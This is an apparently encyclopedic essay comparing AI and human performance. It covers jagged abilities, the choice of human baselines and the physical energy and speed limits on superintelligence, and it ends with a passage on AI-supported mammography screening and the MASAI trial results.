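# Where AI exceeds human performance and where it does not: pattern recognition, optimisation, sustained attention and domain-switching within physical limits

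## What it means for AI to exceed human performance

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) exceeds human performance can mean that a system does better than people at one task, at several, or in virtually all domains, which is general superiority. AI systems outperform people at some tasks, match them at others and fall short at the rest. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AI systems now also read medical scans, forecast the weather, drive taxis and write software, but how well they do varies considerably by task.

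Success at a narrow task is weak evidence of wider ability, and weaker for AI than for a person. Someone who reads Russian novels with ease can almost certainly read a Russian newspaper. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that one skill in a person often predicts similar skills, but in current AI it does not. Claims about how well AI reads mammograms or drives on roads therefore need evidence from those specific tasks.

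Superiority within a single domain also comes in degrees. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, a 2016 entry on the AI Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), grades performance from subhuman (worse than most people) through par-human to superhuman. A weakly superhuman system always beats most people and usually beats everyone, while a strongly superhuman one beats everyone by a clear margin. The top grade is optimal, which means that no better performance is possible. A perfect noughts-and-crosses program is optimal even though a careful child can draw with it every time.

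### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | Inferring a category or quantity from regularities learned from many examples | Telling wasps from hoverflies in photographs |
| Optimisation | Searching a set of possible solutions for one that scores well on a stated measure | Finding a short delivery route through 40 towns |
| Sustained attention | Keeping performance steady on a long or monotonous task | Watching a swimming pool all afternoon |
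| Vigilance decrement | The decline in people's detection of rare signals as a watch goes on | A guard spotting fewer intruders on camera in the second hour than in the first |
| Domain-switching | Moving between kinds of task, whether between familiar ones or to one never met before | Leaving a spreadsheet to calm an angry customer, or learning a new card game |
| Agent | An AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and seeing the results | A model that reads a bug report, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again |
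| Verifiable task | A task whose result a computer can check automatically and quickly | Filling in a sudoku grid |

Domain-switching covers more than one ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI against people, puts switching between tasks under "executive functions" and acquiring new skills under "learning". A model might have one ability without the other, for example if it switches easily between tax law and French grammar but is slow to learn a game that nobody has played before.

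Jaggedness is an uneven profile of abilities, far above people on some tasks and below them on others. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, says in *The Shape of AI* that he and his co-authors coined the phrase "Jagged Frontier" in 2023 to describe how AI did some work very well and other work very badly, in ways that human intuitions about difficulty did not predict. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to the same work, a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues.

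Morris and colleagues also propose measuring how far a model scores above or below the human average on each task. They subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, which expresses how widely people differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 13.2 on a mathematics contest where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so it was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, or 1.02 standard deviations below. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations. Its two results were closer together, so its jaggedness index (the standard deviation of a model's own results across tasks) was 0.91, compared with 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

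Two tasks are far too few for a profile, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method. They also describe the mathematics average as an expert one but the puzzle average simply as human, so the two averages are not alike. A model that was equally bad at everything would score zero on the index, meaning perfectly smooth, so a low score does not imply good performance.

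### Accuracy, throughput and endurance

A system can exceed people on a single task in three ways: it can make fewer errors per item (accuracy), process more items per hour or per dollar (throughput), or work for longer without its performance declining (endurance). Burnell and colleagues treat response speed and correctness as separate measurements, partly because speed depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. They note that a self-driving car has to identify hazards both quickly and correctly.

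An AI system can be much faster than a human expert but slightly less accurate. Suppose a museum has 480,000 photographs of beetles and wants to know which ones show a particular invasive species. An expert labels 60 photographs an hour and gets 4% wrong, while an AI system labels 60,000 an hour and gets 5% wrong. In an eight-hour day, the expert labels 480 photographs and makes about 19 errors, while the system labels the whole collection and makes 24,000.

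The system has a throughput advantage. Even counting only correct answers, it delivers 57,000 an hour against the expert's 57.6, about 990 times as many. It has no accuracy advantage. Whether it has an endurance advantage can't be determined from these numbers, because a daily average doesn't show how error rates change during the day. Suppose the expert's error rate climbs steadily from 2% in the first hour to 6% in the eighth, which still averages 4%, while the system's rate stays at 5%. The system then has an endurance advantage and is more accurate in the last two hours, although the expert is still more accurate over the whole day.

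How much this matters depends on what the museum would do without the system. If it cannot pay the expert for the thousand working days needed to read the collection, most of the photographs would realistically go unread, and a 5% error rate looks rather good. But if every positive label sends out a crew to spray a forest, 24,000 mistakes could be ruinous. The kind of mistake also matters, because a false alarm may require only a second look, while a miss lets the beetle spread. Results from the photographs also don't show whether the system could pin a specimen or persuade a forester to cooperate.

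Mollick describes a study in which researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive summaries of medical evidence. The work took two days, compared with roughly 12 work-years by the traditional method, and the system was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data, as reviewers routinely do. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors but still prevented full automation.

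### The human baseline

The human baseline consists of the people who serve as the comparison (average, expert, the best individual or a team) and the conditions they worked under. Changing it can reverse a result without any change in the AI. The beetle system loses narrowly to the expert, but it would beat a volunteer who gets 10 photographs in 100 wrong. Against three experts who vote on each photograph, it would lose badly. If each expert errs 4% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong about the same photograph is 3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³, or about 0.5%. That is a tenth of the system's error rate. (Experts with the same blind spots would gain less from voting.)

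In one of the best-known early claims for a language model, OpenAI announced in 2023 that GPT-4 had reached the 90th percentile on the US bar exam. Mollick's *Superhuman?* reports that a later analysis put it at the 69th percentile of all test takers and the 48th percentile of those who passed. By that analysis, GPT-4 did better than most people who sit the exam but slightly worse than the typical person who passes it, and these two descriptions suggest very different things about how it compares with lawyers.

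*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) sensibly gives two human reference points for problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics: the mean score of all contestants and the mean score of gold medallists, who make up roughly the top twelfth. The conditions still differ, because contestants have five hours a day for three problems, while the AI gives one response per run.

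Whether AI outperforms people can depend on the tools those people are allowed to use. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, discuss a study in which an AI system diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues, both of which doctors can normally do when a case is difficult. Comparing the system with unaided memory and reasoning is legitimate, but it doesn't show how the system would compare with doctors who have a hospital's usual resources.

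The time allowed for a task can change whether AI or humans score higher. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now old, so the ratios are out of date, but the two-hour result alone would have been misleading about longer work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) also warns that the people who set the RE-Bench baselines could use AI tools, which may have raised the human scores.

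Pay can also affect a human baseline, because it influences how much effort people make. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a benchmark (standard test) made up of ten language tasks. The best systems of the time beat the human baseline on six of them. On one of those six, the people whose answers set the baseline earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On most tasks, people answered only 100 questions while the systems answered the full set, and for one task those 100 were 3% of the test. Most tasks used a majority vote among several people, but one averaged individual scores. Today's models are far stronger than the ones on that leaderboard, but their improvement does not fix the problems with the human baseline.

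For a fair comparison, Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and AI the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools. The people should be a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system is then rated by the share of that sample it outperforms, so a system above the median matches at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost everyone in it. They prefer the 99th percentile to the best human score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

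That baseline suits broad mental abilities but would be nearly useless for specialised work. Most adults cannot read a mammogram, so a system could outperform 99% of them and still be worse than every radiologist. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest using samples of experts for skills with safety or economic consequences. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in AI research, uses an unusually demanding baseline. The organisers recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts then attempted each task with the same computing power, time limit and coding assistant as the AI, and the best human attempt served as the baseline.

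*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Few benchmarks come close to this. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 benchmark reports from a toolkit for testing models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. For the other 48, a reader cannot tell how long people had to answer each question.

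### Three expectations

People who study AI disagree about how far its advantages will extend. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that AI would become generally superior to humans, which he expected within the first third of this century. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and they do many things worse than a single brain, such as holding a conversation.

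Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, expect superhuman specialists rather than one general system, and argue that even human intelligence is not general. Their goal is AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how fast it learns. Because computing power and energy are finite, they think it highly unlikely that a single system for both protein folding and laundry folding would beat a specialist at either task.

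Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, powerful as electricity is. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that there are relatively few real-world mental tasks on which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess, and they predict that it will not do so in forecasting world events. They count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so better AI often improves human performance too.

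Part of this disagreement is about the baseline. Bostrom compares AI with the best individual brains, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with trained people, preferably working in teams and with software. Goldfeder and colleagues think human performance is the wrong target once a field is past its early stages. A system that outperformed every individual in some field but only matched a well-equipped team would count towards superintelligence on Bostrom's definition without contradicting Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

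## What physics allows: energy, speed and size

Physics limits every computer, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. Computing uses energy, signals take time to travel, and the machine has to shed its heat. These limits hold for any design, so researchers can use them to test claims about general superiority without knowing how a future system would work. Some conclude that superintelligence is out of reach on present hardware, while others conclude that machines could think thousands of times faster than people.

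### Three physical limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum energy needed to erase information. Erasing one bit (a 0 or a 1) releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, can therefore erase at most 3.4×10²⁰ bits.

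Ordinary circuits erase bits constantly. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its input bits are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, and the gate keeps no record of which. Reversible circuits, which retain enough information to run backwards, could in principle go below Landauer's limit, but Sandberg (1999) points out in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that they would still need energy to correct errors. Conventional devices have to use much more energy than the limit, because thermal noise would otherwise flip their bits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times the limit.

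Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and no signal travels faster. Nvidia released the H100, an AI chip, in 2022. Its clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, so light covers 16 centimetres per tick. Parts of a machine further apart than this cannot send a message to each other within one tick.

Heat limits how closely a machine's parts can be packed to reduce delays. If a machine doubles in length, width and height, it produces eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface through which to lose it. Sandberg describes the resulting trade-off, in which spreading a machine out makes it easier to cool but slows communication between its parts.

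### Neurons and chips

The table compares a human brain with an H100 chip. The neuron speeds come from *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022), an essay on how close the brain is to physical limits, and the chip's specifications come from Ho and colleagues. The heat figures are based on a spherical 1.2-litre brain and a chip that loses all its heat through one face.

| | Human brain | H100 chip |
|---|---|---|
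| Fastest rate | About 1,000 spikes a second | 1.83 billion ticks a second |
| Signal speed | Up to 100 metres a second | About 150 million metres a second |
| Distance a signal covers per spike or tick | About 10 cm | About 8 cm |
| Power | About 20 watts | 700 watts |
| Heat per square centimetre of surface | About 0.04 watts | About 86 watts |

The chip is more than a million times faster on both measures of speed. The brain makes up for its slow parts by running very many of them in parallel. It has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), and each one both stores and processes information.

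A chip has to fetch most of its numbers from separate memory, which can take far more energy than the arithmetic. Ho and colleagues put the energy at about 80 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for reading a 16-bit number from memory and about 0.15 picojoules for one operation on it. Chip designers therefore try to use each number many times before fetching the next.

### Energy per operation

The brain doesn't do arithmetic the way a chip does, so nobody can count its operations directly. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s) would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as a brain. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in a form like scientific notation.

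Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used several methods to estimate how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. The method Carlsmith gave most weight multiplies the number of spikes that reach synapses each second, roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, by an assumed 1 to 100 operations to model the effect of each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. Neuroscientists have no consensus on the answer.

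An older calculation, in Merkle's *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), used energy instead. It treated a stretch of nerve fibre as a capacitor that discharges and recharges whenever an impulse passes. In this model, moving an impulse one millimetre takes about 5×10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10 watts can power 2×10¹⁵ such steps a second. Merkle assumed about one synapse per millimetre and, after comparing other methods, settled on 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. The two estimates overlap well, though they aren't fully independent because both use simplified models of neurons.

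At Carlsmith's central estimate, a 20-watt brain uses 20 ÷ 10¹⁵ = 2×10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 7×10⁻¹³ joules each, which is 35 times as much. The answer changes greatly across Carlsmith's range:

| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | Brain's energy per operation | Chip's energy use relative to the brain's | Chip power needed to match one brain |
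|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2×10⁻¹² joules | 0.35 times | 7 watts |
| 10¹⁴ | 2×10⁻¹³ joules | 3.5 times | 70 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 2×10⁻¹⁴ joules | 35 times | 700 watts |
| 10¹⁶ | 2×10⁻¹⁵ joules | 350 times | 7 kilowatts |
| 10¹⁷ | 2×10⁻¹⁶ joules | 3,500 times | 70 kilowatts |

At the low end of the estimates for the brain's computing speed, the chip is already more efficient than the brain. The two are equally efficient if the brain performs about 3×10¹³ FLOP/s. This comparison uses the chip's peak performance and leaves out cooling and time spent waiting for data.

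They also leave out memory. Cannell calculates that one graphics chip from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at brain speed but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 chips would hold the network and could run about 1,000 copies of it at once, though moving the data would take a good deal of extra energy. The research group Epoch AI has begun to rate chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Its *Our latest work* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

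Chips are becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives two rates of improvement for leading chips, 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, but the second is equivalent to only 29% a year. Ho and colleagues also cite a doubling time of 2.7 years. If the slower trend has held since 2022, a 2026 chip uses about 2.5×10⁻¹³ joules per operation, and the brain's lead has shrunk to about 12-fold at Carlsmith's central estimate.

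Ho and colleagues also estimate how energy-efficient conventional silicon can become. They add the energy needed to switch transistors to that needed to charge the wires between them. For the transistors, they multiply the energy per switch (3×10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules) by the number of switches per operation (30 to 3,000). The energy for the wires depends on their number, length and capacitance, and on the square of the voltage. They draw many random values from these ranges and get a central estimate of 4.7×10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule.

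They assume that energy use rises with the square of precision, so this corresponds to 2.9×10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times better than the H100. One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, chips would take about 21 years to improve that much. They would then use about a sixth as much energy per operation as the brain if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, but 17 times as much if the top of the range is right.

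### Stiefel and Coggan's energy argument

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue that superintelligence is highly unlikely on present hardware because no country could power it. They start from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in biological detail. Its simulation of 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and ran about 30,000 times slower than a living brain, so each second of brain activity took more than eight hours to simulate.

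Scaling the simulation up to the 10¹¹ neurons of a human brain gives 2.7 gigawatts. Stiefel and Coggan compare this with the 12 watts that they allow for a real brain, multiply by 30,000 to bring the simulation up to full speed, and conclude that the brain is 2.7×10¹³ times as efficient as silicon. They then calculate:

power needed = power of one brain × efficiency ratio × number of people to match × margin of superiority

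They set the margin at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. To outdo one person, a machine would need 12 × 2.7×10¹³ × 1 × 3 ≈ 9.7×10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. To outdo all eight billion people together, which they consider the better test, it would need 7.8×10²⁴ watts.

The paper divides 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts and gets 9×10⁸, but the correct result is 2.25×10⁸, so its totals are four times too high. The Blue Brain computer was also inefficient even for its time. By the paper's own figures, the Frontier supercomputer did about 15 times as many operations per joule. Neither correction defeats the argument, because a machine that outdid one person would still need more than ten times US capacity.

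Stiefel and Coggan's argument depends most on the premise that a machine must do as much computing as the detailed simulation. They agree that the machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they hold that equal intelligence requires equally complex computation and that clever programming is no substitute.

Landauer's limit gives a strong reason to doubt their count. Their simulated brain would need about 4×10²³ operations a second to run at full speed. If a real brain did that many on 12 watts, each would use about 3×10⁻²³ joules, roughly a hundredth of the minimum for erasing a single bit. The brain therefore cannot be doing that many irreversible operations. Much of the simulation's arithmetic must go into reproducing the physics and chemistry of cells, just as a detailed simulation of a candle flame needs a large computer even though the flame itself does no computing.

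Stiefel and Coggan concede that a machine that reproduced what neurons do, without copying their precise biology, might be 1,000 times more efficient. They say this would not solve the problem, but it would cut the power needed to outdo one person to 9.7×10¹¹ watts, slightly below the US capacity of 1.2×10¹² watts. This contradicts their claim that any reasonable assumptions lead to a power requirement orders of magnitude above that of a large industrial nation.

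With Carlsmith's central estimate instead of the simulation, the same formula gives about 2 kilowatts on H100s, as much as an electric kettle uses. Even the top of Carlsmith's range gives only 210 kilowatts.

Outdoing all of humanity at once would take far more power. At 2.1 kilowatts per person, it would need 17 terawatts, about 14 times US generating capacity, although chips at Ho and colleagues' efficiency ceiling could do it on about 80 gigawatts. But this is a strange requirement, because billions of brains spend much of their effort on the same things, such as seeing and walking, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares a machine with the best individual brains in each field.

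If Stiefel and Coggan's count of operations were right, more efficient chips would not make their eight-billion-person machine feasible. Even with a 207-fold improvement in efficiency, it would need 4×10²² watts, over 200,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Their conclusion depends on how many operations intelligence requires, and the brain's energy use suggests that their count is far too high.

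### Falling prices and energy use

AI is becoming cheaper much faster than chips are becoming more efficient. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

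This figure cannot be used directly in Stiefel and Coggan's formula, because it measures money and the formula uses joules. Most of the price decline must come from sources other than more efficient chips, which alone would have cut prices by about a quarter each year. If energy per operation fell 13-fold a year, chips would reach Ho and colleagues' ceiling about two years after the H100.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that prices fall more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year, and attribute the fall to market forces, hardware and better algorithms. Algorithms that reach the same answer in fewer operations save energy as well as money, whereas competition that cuts a supplier's profit margin only lowers the price. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium when a level of performance is new, which would explain why prices fall 75-fold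 a year at first but only 4.7-fold two years later. The energy needed for a given score has probably fallen faster than chip efficiency alone would imply, but we can't tell from prices by how much.

Electricity was also only a small part of the cost of computing when Ho and colleagues made their calculations. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years would cost about $3,000 at US industrial prices. A supplier could therefore have halved its prices without using any less energy. As chips become cheaper to make, electricity will account for a larger share of the cost, and the energy limits will start to constrain prices too.

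Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year, but that the price per completed task stopped falling. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and their use of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) grew faster than the price per token fell. Buyers who always move to the newest model may therefore save nothing, while those content with last year's performance save a lot. Total electricity use is rising because companies install new chips faster than efficiency improves. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

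### How fast a machine could think

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, argue that human brains are far from the physical limits. They think physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions or billions of times faster. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons, by their figure, fire about a hundred times. If the work of one spike took 1,000 sequential transistor operations, a transistor that switches a billion times a second could do the work of a million spikes a second, 10,000 times as many as the neuron.

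The calculation covers only the time that a chain of steps takes, not the energy needed to run all the chains in parallel. That energy is central to Cannell's case, which is that the brain is slow because speed takes a lot of energy. A machine with the brain's layout and efficiency would use about 10 watts at the brain's speed, 10 kilowatts at 1,000 times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. At 10 megawatts, a machine the size of a skull would become hotter than the surface of the sun unless something carried the heat away.

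Cannell concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limits for a machine of its size. Cannell treats a synapse as an analogue multiplier with about 8 bits of precision, which needs around 100,000 charge carriers to keep the noise down. At a tenth of an electronvolt each, they use 1.6×10⁻¹⁵ joules, about a twelfth of the 2×10⁻¹⁴ joules the brain uses per operation at Carlsmith's central estimate. The brain's figure is almost seven million times Landauer's limit, but that limit is the minimum for one bit, and an operation involves much more.

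Ho and colleagues' ceiling for silicon, converted to 8 bits, is about 9×10⁻¹⁶ joules. This is within a factor of two of Cannell's practical limit, and the agreement supports Cannell's estimate because the two calculations are quite different. Both assume conventional components, however. Cannell assumes that a signal in a wire uses a minimum amount of energy for every nanometre it travels, and accepts that light and superconductors can avoid this loss but considers them impractical inside a chip. How close the brain is to these limits also depends on how many operations it performs. If 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough to match it, the brain uses more than 1,000 times as much energy per operation as either limit.

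The two sides disagree less about speed than they seem to. Cannell accepts that chips are a million times faster than neurons, and the 10-watt power limit that keeps the brain slow does not apply to a data centre. At Carlsmith's central estimate, running one brain's worth of computing at 10,000 times human speed would need 10,000 H100s and 7 megawatts, which a large company could easily supply.

Signal delay sets a tighter limit. A fast nerve signal crosses 10 centimetres of brain in a millisecond. A machine running 10,000 times faster would need its signals to cross it in 100 nanoseconds. A signal in a wire travels about 15 metres in that time, so the machine would have to fit in a room about 15 metres across. Fitting 10,000 chips into that room would be awkward but perhaps possible. At a million times human speed, the machine could be only about 15 centimetres across, the size of a grapefruit,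 and would give off 700 megawatts of heat. Even at Ho and colleagues' ceiling, it would give off more than 3 megawatts.

The 10,000-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares calculate is therefore physically plausible, though it would require a lot of power. A million-fold speed-up is not plausible on conventional chips for a machine that communicates internally as a brain does. A design that needed fewer operations or less long-range communication could go faster.

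### Experiments that take physical time

A scientist who thinks 10,000 times faster still has to wait for cells to grow. Suppose a biology project takes 100 days, with 60 spent on reading, planning and analysis and 40 on waiting for cultures. Thinking 10,000 times faster would cut the 60 days to about nine minutes, but the project would still take 40 days. It would be 2.5 times faster overall, and thinking a million times faster would barely improve on that. Similarly, a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years.

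An AI that thinks fast can shorten such projects indirectly, by finding a more informative experiment, so that one round of cultures replaces three, or by planning a hundred experiments to run side by side if the laboratory has room. Simulation can replace some experiments, but chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict systems such as the weather, and some problems become too hard for any computer as they grow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less by 2030 than the digital parts. It adds that success in digital work would create strong incentives to remove the physical bottlenecks.

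Faster thinking speeds up work in some fields much more than in others. A mathematician doesn't have to grow cell cultures, and a programmer can test most code within minutes, so nearly the whole job gets faster. In drug development or farming, much of the time is spent waiting for organisms to grow.

### What the limits exclude and leave open

Physics prevents a single, tightly connected mind from growing without limit. Sandberg calculates that a solid ball of diamond would start to collapse under its own gravity at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, somewhat larger than the Earth's. Light would take 65 milliseconds to cross a computer of that size, during which an H100 chip's clock ticks about 120 million times. The computer's parts would therefore have to work mostly on their own and exchange results occasionally. Sandberg also puts the top speed of molecular components at about 10¹⁵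 changes of state a second, because anything faster takes enough energy to break chemical bonds.

These limits are far above the human level. If 30 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity, one reading of "tens of gigawatts", all powered H100s, the chips could do the arithmetic of about 43 million brains at Carlsmith's central estimate, or 430,000 at the top of his range. Memory, cooling and idle time would reduce both numbers considerably. Even so, energy, speed and size leave room for very large numbers of machines that outdo people in virtually all domains.

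They do not show that anyone can build such machines. Carlsmith assumes the right software, which may be very hard to create, and training a system takes far more computing than running it. One image-recognition network in the report needed about 10¹⁹ operations to train, a billion times the roughly 10¹⁰ it needed to classify a picture.

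## Reading mammograms: pattern recognition at scale

Once trained, an image network can score millions of pictures cheaply. Breast screening is an obvious use because radiologists examine hundreds of mammograms (breast X-rays) a week, nearly all of them normal, and there are too few radiologists. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* puts the UK's shortfall at 30%. Screening is also good for testing AI because programmes record who later turns out to have cancer.

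### How a network learns to score a scan

A mammogram is a grid of brightness values. A convolutional network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across it. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the brightness values beneath them and adds up the results. The total is high where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Early filters respond to edges and bright specks. Later filters work on the output of the early ones and respond to larger structures, such as a dense mass with spikes radiating from it. The last layer turns the filters' outputs into a score, usually between 0 and 1.

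The filters start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them. Suppose the network gives a cancer score of 0.2 to a scan from a woman whose biopsy showed cancer. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the score for the right answer, here −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the score rises to 0.3, the penalty falls to 1.20. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each number would alter the penalty, then shifts every number slightly in the direction that lowers it. Over millions of these steps, the filters come to pick out whatever separates the cancers from the rest, which can include things unrelated to cancer, such as the look of a particular scanner's images.

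The German company Vara trained its networks on more than two million images, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The labels (normal, benign or malignant) came from radiologists' reports and biopsies, and later screening rounds confirmed the normal labels. Radiologists also drew outlines on more than 200,000 images.

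Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a decision, and Vara uses two. About 60% of scans score low enough for a "normal" tag, about 1.5% score high enough to trigger an alert, and the rest get neither.

### Two readers, and the cancers that appear between rounds

European guidelines recommend that two people read every mammogram. In Germany two radiologists read each one independently, and if either is suspicious they meet with a head radiologist to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. English centres send disagreements to arbitration, and some also send every proposed recall. Double reading finds slightly more cancers than single reading, with a difference of 0.44 per 1,000 women in a meta-analysis cited by Lång (2023).

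An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a screening that did not find it and before the next round. Some were visible on the scan but the readers missed them, while others grew afterwards. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom screening detects, usually calculated as the cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears. Either figure alone is easy to inflate, since a programme that recalled everyone would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

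### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers.

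In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10 (7.2% of the total), and one read each of the rest. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists were told to look at only after reading the examination themselves.

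| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (from the published rates) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers in 44% fewer readings and raised almost the same number of false alarms. They found 2.3 times as many cancers per reading, a large throughput advantage, although the trial did not measure how long the readings took.

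Both columns describe the performance of radiologists, who made every recall decision and often overruled Transpara. It flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 38.9% of them. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 they did recall. MASAI therefore shows that radiologists with AI outperform radiologists without it, but not how well Transpara would perform alone. The trial also can't separate the effect of Transpara's marks from that of its risk scores. The designers showed readers the scores hoping to make them more alert on high-risk scans and less prone to false alarms on low-risk ones.

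The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Two randomised groups of this size should contain nearly the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 420 in total and the other group 355. Chance would produce a gap that wide only about one time in fifty. Some of the extra cancers must be ones that would otherwise have surfaced after the two-year follow-up, and finding them sooner is a real gain if earlier treatment helps. Others may never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity without reducing the number of interval cancers within the two years.

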